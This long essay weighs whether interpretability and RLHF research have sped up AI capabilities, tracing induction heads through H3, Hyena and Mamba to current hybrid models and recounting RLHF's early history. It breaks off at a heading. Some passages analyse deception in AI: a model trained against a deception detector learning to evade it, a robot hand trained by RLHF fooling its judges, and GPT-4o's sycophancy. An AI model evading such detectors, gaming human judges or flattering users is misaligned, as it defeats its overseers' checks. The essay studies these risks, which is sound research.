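Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a signed opinion that interpretability had so far had little impact on capabilities or alignment, mainly because "we aren't very good at it". If the field succeeds, he expects it to be valuable for both, in a fairly correlated way, but far better on net than most capabilities work. He thought the interesting question was whether some directions within the field advance capabilities much more than alignment, which would give them a high *k* in the notation above.

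Hobbhahn and Chan guess that foundational insights are the riskiest interpretability research to publish, because they can change how people design and train models. They are less worried about probing, which tests whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information, and hardly worried about a paper that finds one more example of a known kind of circuit. Within research on superposition, they similarly think that a method for breaking a network's activity into a sparse set of concepts is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that would let people decode superposed concepts everywhere in the network.

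NicholasKross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, proposed judging research instead by whether it gives people more control. In this view, understanding a model's thoughts better is dangerous without a reliable way to change them, while research that helps people steer the model is less dangerous. Nanda's example of a project that "easily boosts capabilities and alignment" is interpretability-assisted RLHF, in which researchers use what they see inside a model to make it more steerable. That is almost exactly the kind of research NicholasKross considers safer. Nanda thought it important to try despite the boost to capabilities. He seems right that it would boost capabilities, because an AI that does what its users want is worth more to them, whether or not it is safe in the long run.

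Bushnaq's GPT-2 standard is also open to challenge, because he offered it as a rough idea and didn't derive it from anything. If detecting deception requires enough understanding to write a language model by hand, interpretability offers no low-risk route to alignment. But researchers could publish a fairly crude detector without learning how to build a better model, if such a detector were enough. Bushnaq's pessimism was still reasonable, because nobody had shown in 2023 that a crude detector would work on a model capable enough to hide its intentions.

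### How the insight reaches people who build AI

The fourth premise makes this a dispute about publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that most people in machine learning either care about improving capabilities or have jobs that reward it. A widely read paper will therefore have more readers who want to build stronger AI than readers who want to align it, although the second group may read it more carefully.

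NicholasKross tested the premise with an imaginary laboratory that does only interpretability research and never publishes its results. If it trains its own large models, it could advance capabilities by itself. If it shares its findings with a few leading AI companies, they will probably use them to improve their models. If it shares nothing, it wastes its donors' money. He concluded that the laboratory loses whatever it does. But wasted donations are a much smaller loss than faster progress towards dangerous AI. A laboratory that studies existing models and shares nothing does little damage, so the example mostly supports the fourth premise.

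A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked whether someone who invented a tool that could explain every circuit in a network in simple terms should publish it. Another commenter found the case unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up the field, and such a tool would have nearly finished the field's work. The benefit of publishing may therefore shrink as the field nears that point, just as the possible harm becomes largest, so a policy of openness might stop making sense as the tools improve.

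Publication also matters less when the researchers work for a company that builds AI, since their colleagues can use a result before anyone outside has seen it. This is partly why the long exchange in the comments about Anthropic's interpretability team matters. In response to the argument from intent, a commenter objected that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. The person who had made the argument replied that this might be true of the company but didn't seem true of the team.

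The objector guessed that the interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities, because in their experience a whole organisation's incentives predict behaviour better than a single team's. A third person doubted that managers were setting research directions or targets with this in mind. They expected the team to have almost complete autonomy, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. The objector then described a milder pressure. People want to do work that excites their colleagues, and colleagues at an AI company are most excited by things connected to capabilities. The objector thought this probably wasn't the main pressure on the team but was likely to be substantial.

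Another commenter believed that the team would love to make neural networks much better understood without making them smarter, but that a possible capabilities edge was still part of why the company considered the research worth supporting. This seems the most plausible position, and it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Someone also cited a comment by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for his interpretability research, as evidence that the company had such a commitment. The objector read Olah as saying only that Anthropic doesn't pursue capability advances for their own sake, which would still allow it to pursue them to learn about safety or to improve its competitive position.

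No participant offered evidence from inside Anthropic. If the objector is right, withholding papers would keep the insights from Anthropic's competitors and from alignment researchers elsewhere, but not from Anthropic's own engineers. Casper's opinion suggests a different remedy, which is that people who do risky research should have no stake in the profits it might bring.

The same commenters disagreed about whether Olah's writing makes people better engineers. One said that it is among the most commonly used material in machine learning courses, and that anyone trying to build general AI as fast as possible would want to hire him. The other replied that courses use it because it is interesting and well presented, and that they also teach proofs that the standard training algorithm is correct, which few engineers need. A third commenter said Olah's blog mostly covered research on vision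 models that hadn't improved those models, and research on an older type of network that transformers had displaced. The reply was that ideas carry over, since people who study language models still use the concept, from vision research, that simple features combine into complex ones.

The sceptic and their opponent tried to settle the disagreement with a bet. The sceptic offered even odds that if someone asked good engineers what to read to become better at their job, no interpretability piece by Olah would be among the ten most frequent answers. The sceptic thought the real odds were nearer four to one, which gives Olah about a 20 per cent chance of making the list. The opponent wanted two to one in their own favour, which implies a chance between 33 and 50 per cent. Their estimates were closer than the argument suggested, and both thought Olah probably wouldn't make the list.

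### Advice in the signed opinions

Nanda cared most about which research people do and what the field admires. He wanted a large field that prizes scientific understanding of models, and said he would be sad if making models better became the high-status thing to do. He thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard because a large field has to include academics who are excited about capabilities. He would instead ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracing indirect effects, such as what someone might later build on a fundamental insight, was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile.

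Nanda's test would catch a training trick presented as interpretability research, but not the induction heads paper, which greatly improved people's understanding and affected capabilities only through how others used it. Yet Nanda lists induction heads among the direct effects that concern him, so even his own account doesn't clearly separate direct effects from indirect ones.

He also thought that newcomers worry far too much, because someone's first project without a mentor probably won't be good research, let alone advance capabilities by accident. He thought they would do better to concentrate on learning. Hobbhahn and Chan gave nearly the same advice, adding that anyone convinced that their project is dangerous should ask someone more senior.

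A contributor who signed only as Richard favored publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered the issue such a low priority that he assumed objectors were mostly following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than estimating consequences. He thought people who wanted to reason about moral rules had bigger priorities, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI laboratories.

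Casper doubted that interpretability was the right field to ask about. Much of it might not matter to engineers working on either safety or capabilities, whereas RLHF was "currently changing the world" and had already prompted hasty attempts to decide whether it had been good or bad. Bushnaq, by contrast, wanted the field to prepare for the possibility that its research would succeed. Organisations had almost no way to share sensitive findings with each other, and he proposed starting with honour-based confidentiality agreements, because building that trust later could take valuable time.

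### Whether interpretability helps alignment at all

All of these opinions assume that good interpretability would help alignment. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed this in August 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Nanda had earlier listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce AI risk, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. His general objection was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it some other way. He suspected that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had stopped its interpretability work for this reason. He thought the objection applied particularly to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal.

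Segerie defended his view in a dialogue with Bushnaq, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. One proposal for catching deception is to list every type of concept that a model represents and check for dangerous ones. Segerie found this very poorly specified, and said that similar attempts with vision models hadn't quite worked. There might also be no particular part of the model responsible for deception. He preferred to monitor warning signs in behaviour, or to prevent deception from arising. But he said he had changed his mind a bit after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper in which Anthropic researchers separated the activity of a small language model into thousands of more readable features.

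If Segerie's critique is right, *a*, the benefit to alignment, is close to zero. If the third premise also holds, and usefulness for alignment is proportional to usefulness for capabilities, then *c* is close to zero too, and interpretability wastes talented people's time without endangering anyone. If the two aren't proportional, the field could be useless for catching deception and still give engineers good ideas, which would be worse than anything Bushnaq described. The discovery of induction heads is weak evidence against proportionality, since it inspired new architectures before anyone had used it to make a model safer.

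### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper gave three different answers in 2023, but all three co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 survey of the field's open problems. Bushnaq could have contributed to the survey and still been worried, because a list of unsolved problems helps a capabilities researcher much less than a solution would.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" while it was thinking such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. Interpretability could therefore help persuade people outside the field that the danger is real, which is a different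 kind of benefit from the ones that Hobbhahn and Chan weighed. It depends on publication more than most benefits do, because those people have to see the evidence. Segerie had doubted that the tools of 2023 could supply such evidence. He wrote that if DeepMind had announced at that time that it had found a deceptive model, it certainly wouldn't have found it using interpretability alone.

Anthropic now says its interpretability researchers are increasingly applying their methods to real models. In one project, they trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity from numbers into readable text. The translations describe what the model is thinking about, but they don't account for every circuit that produced the thought, as the tool that commenters imagined in 2023 would. Still, this is much closer to something an engineer could use, and it makes the third of Hobbhahn and Chan's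 paths, faster work on existing models, more important than it was when researchers mainly studied small ones.

Some people have also begun to worry that AI systems could use interpretability tools to improve themselves, a concern raised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* An AI that could read and edit its own mechanisms might become more capable without slow retraining. Withholding the research from publication would make little difference if the company running the AI already had the tools. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built are some evidence that this worry is less urgent. They improved other models mainly by trying training methods and keeping whatever scored best, so AI systems may be able to speed up AI research without interpretability.

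Nanda's team has changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that researchers no longer have to "blindly fumble in the dark" because they can get better empirical feedback. He wants the team to use interpretability researchers' distinctive skills, even on work that isn't interpretability in the usual sense. These skills include intervening on a model's internal activity, for instance to steer it away from thinking that it is being tested, and investigating closely why a model behaves as it does, with or without looking inside it.

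*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers have to commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric. Its example is activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity. An oracle may be useful, but it is a learned interface, and the thoughts it reports could be fabricated. In 2023, Nanda himself did not want a field "where the goal is to make a number go up".

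A team that gives up on understanding whole networks is less likely to reach the level of insight that Bushnaq considered dangerous, but whether it should publish still depends a lot on which metric it tries to improve. Getting better at stopping a model from noticing a test, for example, needn't make the model more capable. A team that instead tries to improve how well people can steer models in general is doing the kind of work that Nanda expected to help both capabilities and alignment.

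## What interpretability has contributed to stronger models

In 2023, the main example supporting the argument that interpretability research advances capabilities was the discovery of induction heads, which inspired two model designs. Enough has happened since then to trace what the discovery led to, how useful it was and whether it was necessary. Attention sinks and the use of interpretability during training are also relevant, although their effects are harder to measure.

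### Induction heads

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its attention heads give each earlier token a weight and bring forward information from those with the most weight. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the token after it, so B contains information about A. At the second A, the later head uses that information to locate B and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the two heads make "sat" more likely. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

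*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones.

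*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some causal evidence for bigger models. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm.

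Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for the research. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix current problems and anticipate later ones, and they worried that in-context learning might one day allow hidden optimisation while a model was running. But they also identified a specific ability of transformers when other researchers were trying to build models that needed less computation and wanted to know what their designs lacked.

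### From recall tasks to H3 and Hyena

One cheaper alternative was the *state space model*, which reads a text from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ the summary and *y*ᵢ the output, then

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

where training sets the four matrices. The model never has to compare every token with every other, so long texts cost far less than they do with attention. But these models were noticeably worse at language.

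To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, borrowed two small tests from the induction heads research. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart, and they built the H3 layer to do both:

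output = **Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

**Q**, **K** and **V** are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The shift model delays its input, so when the text reads "a 3", the delayed copy holds "a" when "3" arrives. Multiplying the delayed copy by the current input passes "3" to the diagonal model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by **Q** releases the "3". The delay works much like the head that marks each token with its predecessor.

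The table below gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models on the tests and the perplexity of 125-million-parameter models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
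|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Used alone, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. The H3 and GSS hybrids, which each keep two attention layers, both beat the transformer. The GSS hybrid's perplexity was only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid's, even though GSS had failed the induction head task almost completely. Presumably the attention layers handled the recall, so it mattered much less whether the other layers could do it. These are small models, and average perplexity may not be very sensitive to recall, but the comparison suggests that the idea taken from interpretability helped a lot in a model without attention and rather little in a hybrid.

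Fu and colleagues scaled the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. On the Pile, a large collection of text, it had a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second after a 1,536-token prompt, compared with 520 for a transformer. Training at this scale also depended on FlashConv, a faster way to run the calculations on graphics chips, which did not come from research on induction heads.

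In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and removed attention altogether. They made the recall tests harder, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added other tests such as counting and arithmetic. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent and H3 scored 0.6 per cent. They used the tests to choose between versions of the design, and found that models ranked in the same order on the tests as on real text. Researchers can therefore avoid many expensive training runs by testing tiny models first.

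At 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer. It used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations in training instead of 4.77 × 10¹⁹, a reduction of about 18 per cent, which Poli and colleagues round to 20. A smaller version reduced computation very little. Hyena layers ran twice as fast as a highly optimised form of attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and a hundred times as fast at 64,000, but were no faster on short texts.

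### Whether the advance persisted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that H3 and Hyena will probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and that designs of this type are unlikely to become the state of the art. The episode still made its author take the risk of publishing more seriously. A commenter replied that other capabilities papers had credited interpretability, but that none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale. The commenter cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat designs that build in human insight.

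This reply needs revising because Mamba, a state space model, connects H3 to several large models now in use. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) started from an induction heads task, citing Olsson and colleagues, and from another task in which a model has to copy some tokens and ignore others. They took from these tasks the intuition that a model should choose what to remember according to what it is reading. Earlier state space models treated every token by the same fixed rule. Mamba makes parts of the rule depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and ignore filler words. Its basic block also combines the H3 design with another standard component. Tri Dao had been one of the two lead researchers on H3, so the line of influence is very direct.

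NVIDIA's open models use Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mostly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers. Mixture-of-experts layers use only part of the network for each token. The largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 hybrid, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA kept the combination of Mamba and attention for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

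Other developers do this too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines published hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters. Qwen3.5, for instance, has three layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, and Kimi Linear replaces most of its attention layers with a related type. Both types are forms of *linear attention*, which, like a state space model, stores a fixed-size summary instead of the whole text. None of these models uses the original H3 or Hyena layer. The companies behind the most capable closed models publish little about their architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

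Models use such layers to save memory. An attention layer stores information about every token it has read. Going by the dimensions NVIDIA gives for Nemotron 3 Ultra, each attention layer stores 2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token, while each Mamba layer stores 256 × 64 × 128, or about 2.1 million, however long the text is. The two layers store the same amount at 4,096 tokens. At a million tokens, which the model can accept, an attention layer stores about 244 times as much as a Mamba layer.

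NVIDIA reports that, with an input of 8,000 tokens and an output of 64,000, Nemotron 3 Ultra generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi-K2.6, with similar accuracy. It was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen-3.5, which is also a hybrid. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the Mamba layers, because the models differ in size and NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the others. But they suggest that hybrids generate long outputs much faster.

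So a design that owes something to interpretability did remain useful at scale, but the benefit was lower cost. Nobody has shown that it makes large models smarter than transformers trained with the same care. Cheaper output is still a capabilities gain, particularly for AI agents that write tens of thousands of tokens while working on a task. Such long outputs mattered less when H3 appeared, so the value of the original finding has depended partly on how people came to use language models.

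The later papers say less about where the idea came from. NVIDIA justifies Nemotron 3 Ultra's architecture by saying it needs less compute for attention and less memory, and doesn't mention recall tasks when introducing the design. Engineers who adopt an established layer have no reason to retell its history, so someone who looked for the influence of interpretability only in the reports on finished models would miss it.

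### Whether others would have found it anyway

Gated DeltaNet has a partly separate history. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined Mamba-2's method of forgetting with the *delta rule*, which dates from 1960. The layer's memory is a matrix **S** that stores associations between keys and values. When it reads a key **k** with value **v**, it updates the memory as follows:

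**S**ₜ = α**S**ₜ₋₁(**I** − β**kk**ᵀ) + β**vk**ᵀ

The term with **I** − β**kk**ᵀ erases the old value for that key, and the last term writes the new one. If β is 1 and **k** has length 1, querying the updated memory with **k** returns exactly **v**. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly everything else fades.

Gated DeltaNet partly achieved its aim of better recall. In a test that required 1.3-billion-parameter models to find a number hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, it scored 92.2 per cent, compared with 56.2 for Mamba-2 and 18.6 for the delta rule alone. Its score fell to 29.6 per cent when the text was twice as long, which helps explain why developers keep some full attention layers.

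But researchers were already interested in recall before Olsson and colleagues published their paper on induction heads. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, credit the original DeltaNet to a paper by Schlag and others, who proposed it in 2021, a year before the Olsson paper, to improve associative recall. Fu and colleagues trace the associative recall task to a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory. People studying alternatives to attention therefore already had one of the two H3 tests, and at least one group had designed a layer to do better on that kind of problem.

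DeltaNet was delayed mostly by an engineering problem. The original training method processed tokens one after another, which wastes the parallel hardware that modern training depends on, and few people took up the design until the 2024 paper found a way around this. Gu and Dao give a similar account of Mamba. They call its selection mechanism "quite natural", connect it to the gates in older recurrent networks, and mention earlier attempts at special cases. State space models had used fixed rules largely because these were fast to compute, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm to make a selective model practical.

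Somebody would therefore probably have built good hybrids without the induction heads paper. Transformers needed a lot of compute on long texts, many groups wanted a replacement, and ordinary testing would have exposed the replacements' poor recall. The paper probably helped by explaining why recall mattered so much and by encouraging people to use quick tests for it. This plausibly saved some months of work, but nobody has measured the effect, and the close link between H3 and Mamba makes it hard to rule out a larger one.

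### Attention sinks

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* uses a broader definition of interpretability that includes research on attention sinks. The case for the field's influence looks stronger under that definition. Christopher Potts wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025.

A head's attention weights come from a formula called the *softmax*. If **q** represents what the head is looking for and **k**ᵢ what token *i* offers, the weight on that token is

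exp(**k**ᵢ · **q**) / Σⱼ exp(**k**ⱼ · **q**)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, but when there isn't one, it still can't give every token a weight of zero. Models often learn to put the attention on an "attention sink", a token with little meaning, such as the first in the text, where it does little harm.

An engineer who saves memory by discarding the oldest tokens may discard the sink, and heads that relied on it will spread their weight over tokens that matter. The engineer can avoid this by keeping a few early tokens, or by changing the design so that a head has somewhere harmless to put unneeded weight. Potts's examples include "register tokens", extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of an image, which he says improved vision transformers. He gives no figures for any of these gains.

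It is also harder to credit safety research here than with H3, because an engineer whose model breaks when old tokens disappear will investigate anyway. Potts argues that interpretability has contributed to almost every major innovation, and on his definition it has. His argument is a good reply to people who think analysis is useless, but it does little to help a safety team decide whether to publish a paper.

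The choice of definition also affects the dispute over the Bitter Lesson. The commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* was asked for exceptions to it besides attention and listed residual connections (which let information skip layers), layer normalisation, and better ways of encoding each token's position. Potts uses position encodings as evidence of interpretability's value. In his account, researchers studied what transformers had learned, recognised the limits of the early encodings, and found alternatives that helped make very long inputs possible. Both therefore agree that better position encodings remained useful as models were scaled up, but only Potts attributes them to interpretability.

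Analysis also often follows a new design. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* studies extremely large values inside a network, which Potts mentions alongside attention sinks. It tests whether these values spike before the attention layers in hybrid models and plateau between them, using 12 published models from four families. Developers had already released those models, so interpretability researchers were catching up with a newer design, as in the pattern James Payor described.

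### Interpretability as a training signal

A developer can also use interpretability during training, without designing a new architecture. Neel Nanda made an early proposal of this kind, interpretability-assisted RLHF. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire took up the approach with work on steering training by a model's internal *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts.

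Interpretability is attractive because ordinary training judges only a model's output. A model that gives the right answer because it understands the problem gets the same reward as one that guesses, and a human judge may not be able to tell an accurate claim from one the model confidently made up. If an internal feature tracks the model's uncertainty, a developer could use it to discourage the model from presenting guesses as facts, even where nobody has checked the facts. Internal features might also let developers correct a bad habit without retraining the model on thousands of new examples. Both uses would make the model more useful, so this work is capabilities research as well as safety research.

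The objection is that training on an internal signal may spoil it as a check on the model. Suppose a developer has a detector *d* for deceptive thinking and trains the model to maximise

reward for the output − λ × *d*(internal activity)

where λ sets how much the detector counts. The model can score well by ceasing to deceive, or by deceiving in a way that the detector doesn't recognise. The formula rewards both equally, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

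Training models against a deception detector can make it useless, even if it was good to begin with. If a detector flags 90 per cent of deceptive models and 10 per cent of honest ones, passing it cuts the odds that a model is deceptive to one-ninth of what they were. But if the developer trains every model until it passes, honest and deceptive models will both pass, and the result will no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and Chan's warning about published tests for deception applies here too.

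People who favour the approach reasonably reply that the same problem affects every training signal, including human judgements of a model's answers, and that developers have to train on something. Developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. They can also run the detector on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the new model's text. The new model then can't lower its score by changing its own internal activity, although it may still learn to write text that fools the frozen copy.

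These precautions make the approach more reasonable for faults that people can eventually verify, such as invented facts, because someone will notice if the detector fails and the model still makes things up. But a detector may be the only evidence of deception, so a developer who trains on it risks losing that evidence without finding out. It is safer to leave deception detectors out of training until there is an independent way to tell whether the deception has gone.

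The size of the gain is easier to establish here than for H3. A developer can train the same model with and without the internal signal, using the same amount of computation, and compare the results. A comparison with a good method that uses only outputs would also be useful. If that method does just as well, interpretability has added little, even if the model has improved a great deal.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

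The hybrids are the clearest evidence that safety-motivated interpretability can influence large models, and they show that this influence can take years to become visible. Olsson and colleagues published in March 2022, and NVIDIA released its 550-billion-parameter hybrid in 2026. In 2023, the evidence consisted of two promising designs tested on fairly small models. The sceptical reply to the H3 case study was a fair reading at the time, but it was too early to conclude that nothing would last. The same commenter had allowed for this, noting that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

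How widely people use hybrids doesn't measure how much the finding hastened dangerous AI. Even if the finding brought hybrids forward by six months, dangerous AI would not necessarily arrive six months sooner. More efficient long outputs are only one contribution to progress, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) still reports that linear attention becomes faster only at around 8,000 tokens. The six months would also overlap with other groups' work on the same problem. An effect of weeks seems more plausible than one of many months, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

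Any net judgement also has to include the benefit to safety, which is no easier to find. Potts, who wants interpretability to succeed, wrote in 2025 that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using research on its circuits.

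A commenter on the H3 case study argued that interpretability had produced as few lasting gains for alignment as for capabilities, and that more papers had tried to use it for capabilities than for alignment. The commenter could name only one new alignment method from interpretability, activation additions, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others in the thread suggested a similar steering method and a technique for editing facts a model has learned. The commenter advised researchers to study models' values in particular, since general exploration of how networks work would turn up more that was useful for capabilities.

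Another reader pointed out that a discovery doesn't necessarily help capabilities more than alignment just because capabilities are easier to improve. If there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable method could be extremely valuable for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The history of the hybrids supports the first claim, because designers had other ways to improve recall. The second is still a hope, because interpretability hasn't yet produced a method that alignment researchers couldn't do without.

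## Whether RLHF research hastened powerful AI

RLHF is easier to connect to the models in use today than induction heads are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes it as the main method for preparing language models for release, with examples including GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Casper thought the question of side effects was more pressing for RLHF than for interpretability. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, for safety reasons, so the dispute is over how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of their work and whether they learned enough to justify it.

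### How RLHF works

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict how text continues in its training data. When given a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. RLHF makes the model more likely to give answers people like.

The developer first has the model write two answers to each of many prompts, and asks people which they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded comparisons, typically with a formula like this:

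P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88. The judges only have to pick the better answer, without scoring either one.

The developer then trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

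*r*(answer) − β log(*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(answer) / *p*ₒₗd(answer))

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the model gives the answer after and before this training, and β sets how much the second term counts. That term penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange answers that score well and that nobody wants. Developers usually repeat the cycle with fresh answers from the new model.

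People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, and recognising one is easier than defining it. But RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the judges. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with RLHF to grasp an object. The judges saw flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it.

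In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, explained his reasons for doing it. He believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected the simple version of this to have problems, since consequences are hard to evaluate and a system could behave well until it was in a position to do sudden harm. He was also considering more elaborate schemes, such as *iterated amplification*, in which people use AI systems to handle parts of a problem too hard for them alone. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. He intended the RLHF work to change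 their minds and to provide the machinery for the more elaborate schemes.

### From toy tasks to ChatGPT

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback simulated by an algorithm instead of feedback from people. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. The resulting paper described training agents to perform simple behaviours in toy environments, and it did a great deal to interest deep reinforcement learning researchers in human feedback. A prototype with language models that year looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, thought language was the most important domain and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until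 it seemed ready for products.

Some of the team then applied RLHF to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI reported that its human labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Taken at face value, this result means that RLHF made a small model more useful to people than a more than hundredfold increase in scale did.

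In 2021 John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that Schulman presented it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers with alignment motives joined. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Meanwhile, at DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had thought the method was too easy to succeed, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic trained an assistant in much the same way.

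Wanting to study human feedback also gave people at OpenAI a reason to build bigger models. Ngo cites a 2019 interview in which Amodei said he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo also cites Irving's recollection that when the models struggled to follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this internally. Christiano has said that the main argument for harm concerns safety-minded people helping to train language models, rather than RLHF itself. A correct estimate of RLHF's effect on timelines can therefore leave out the larger effect of the same people's work on training language models.

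### Christiano's defence

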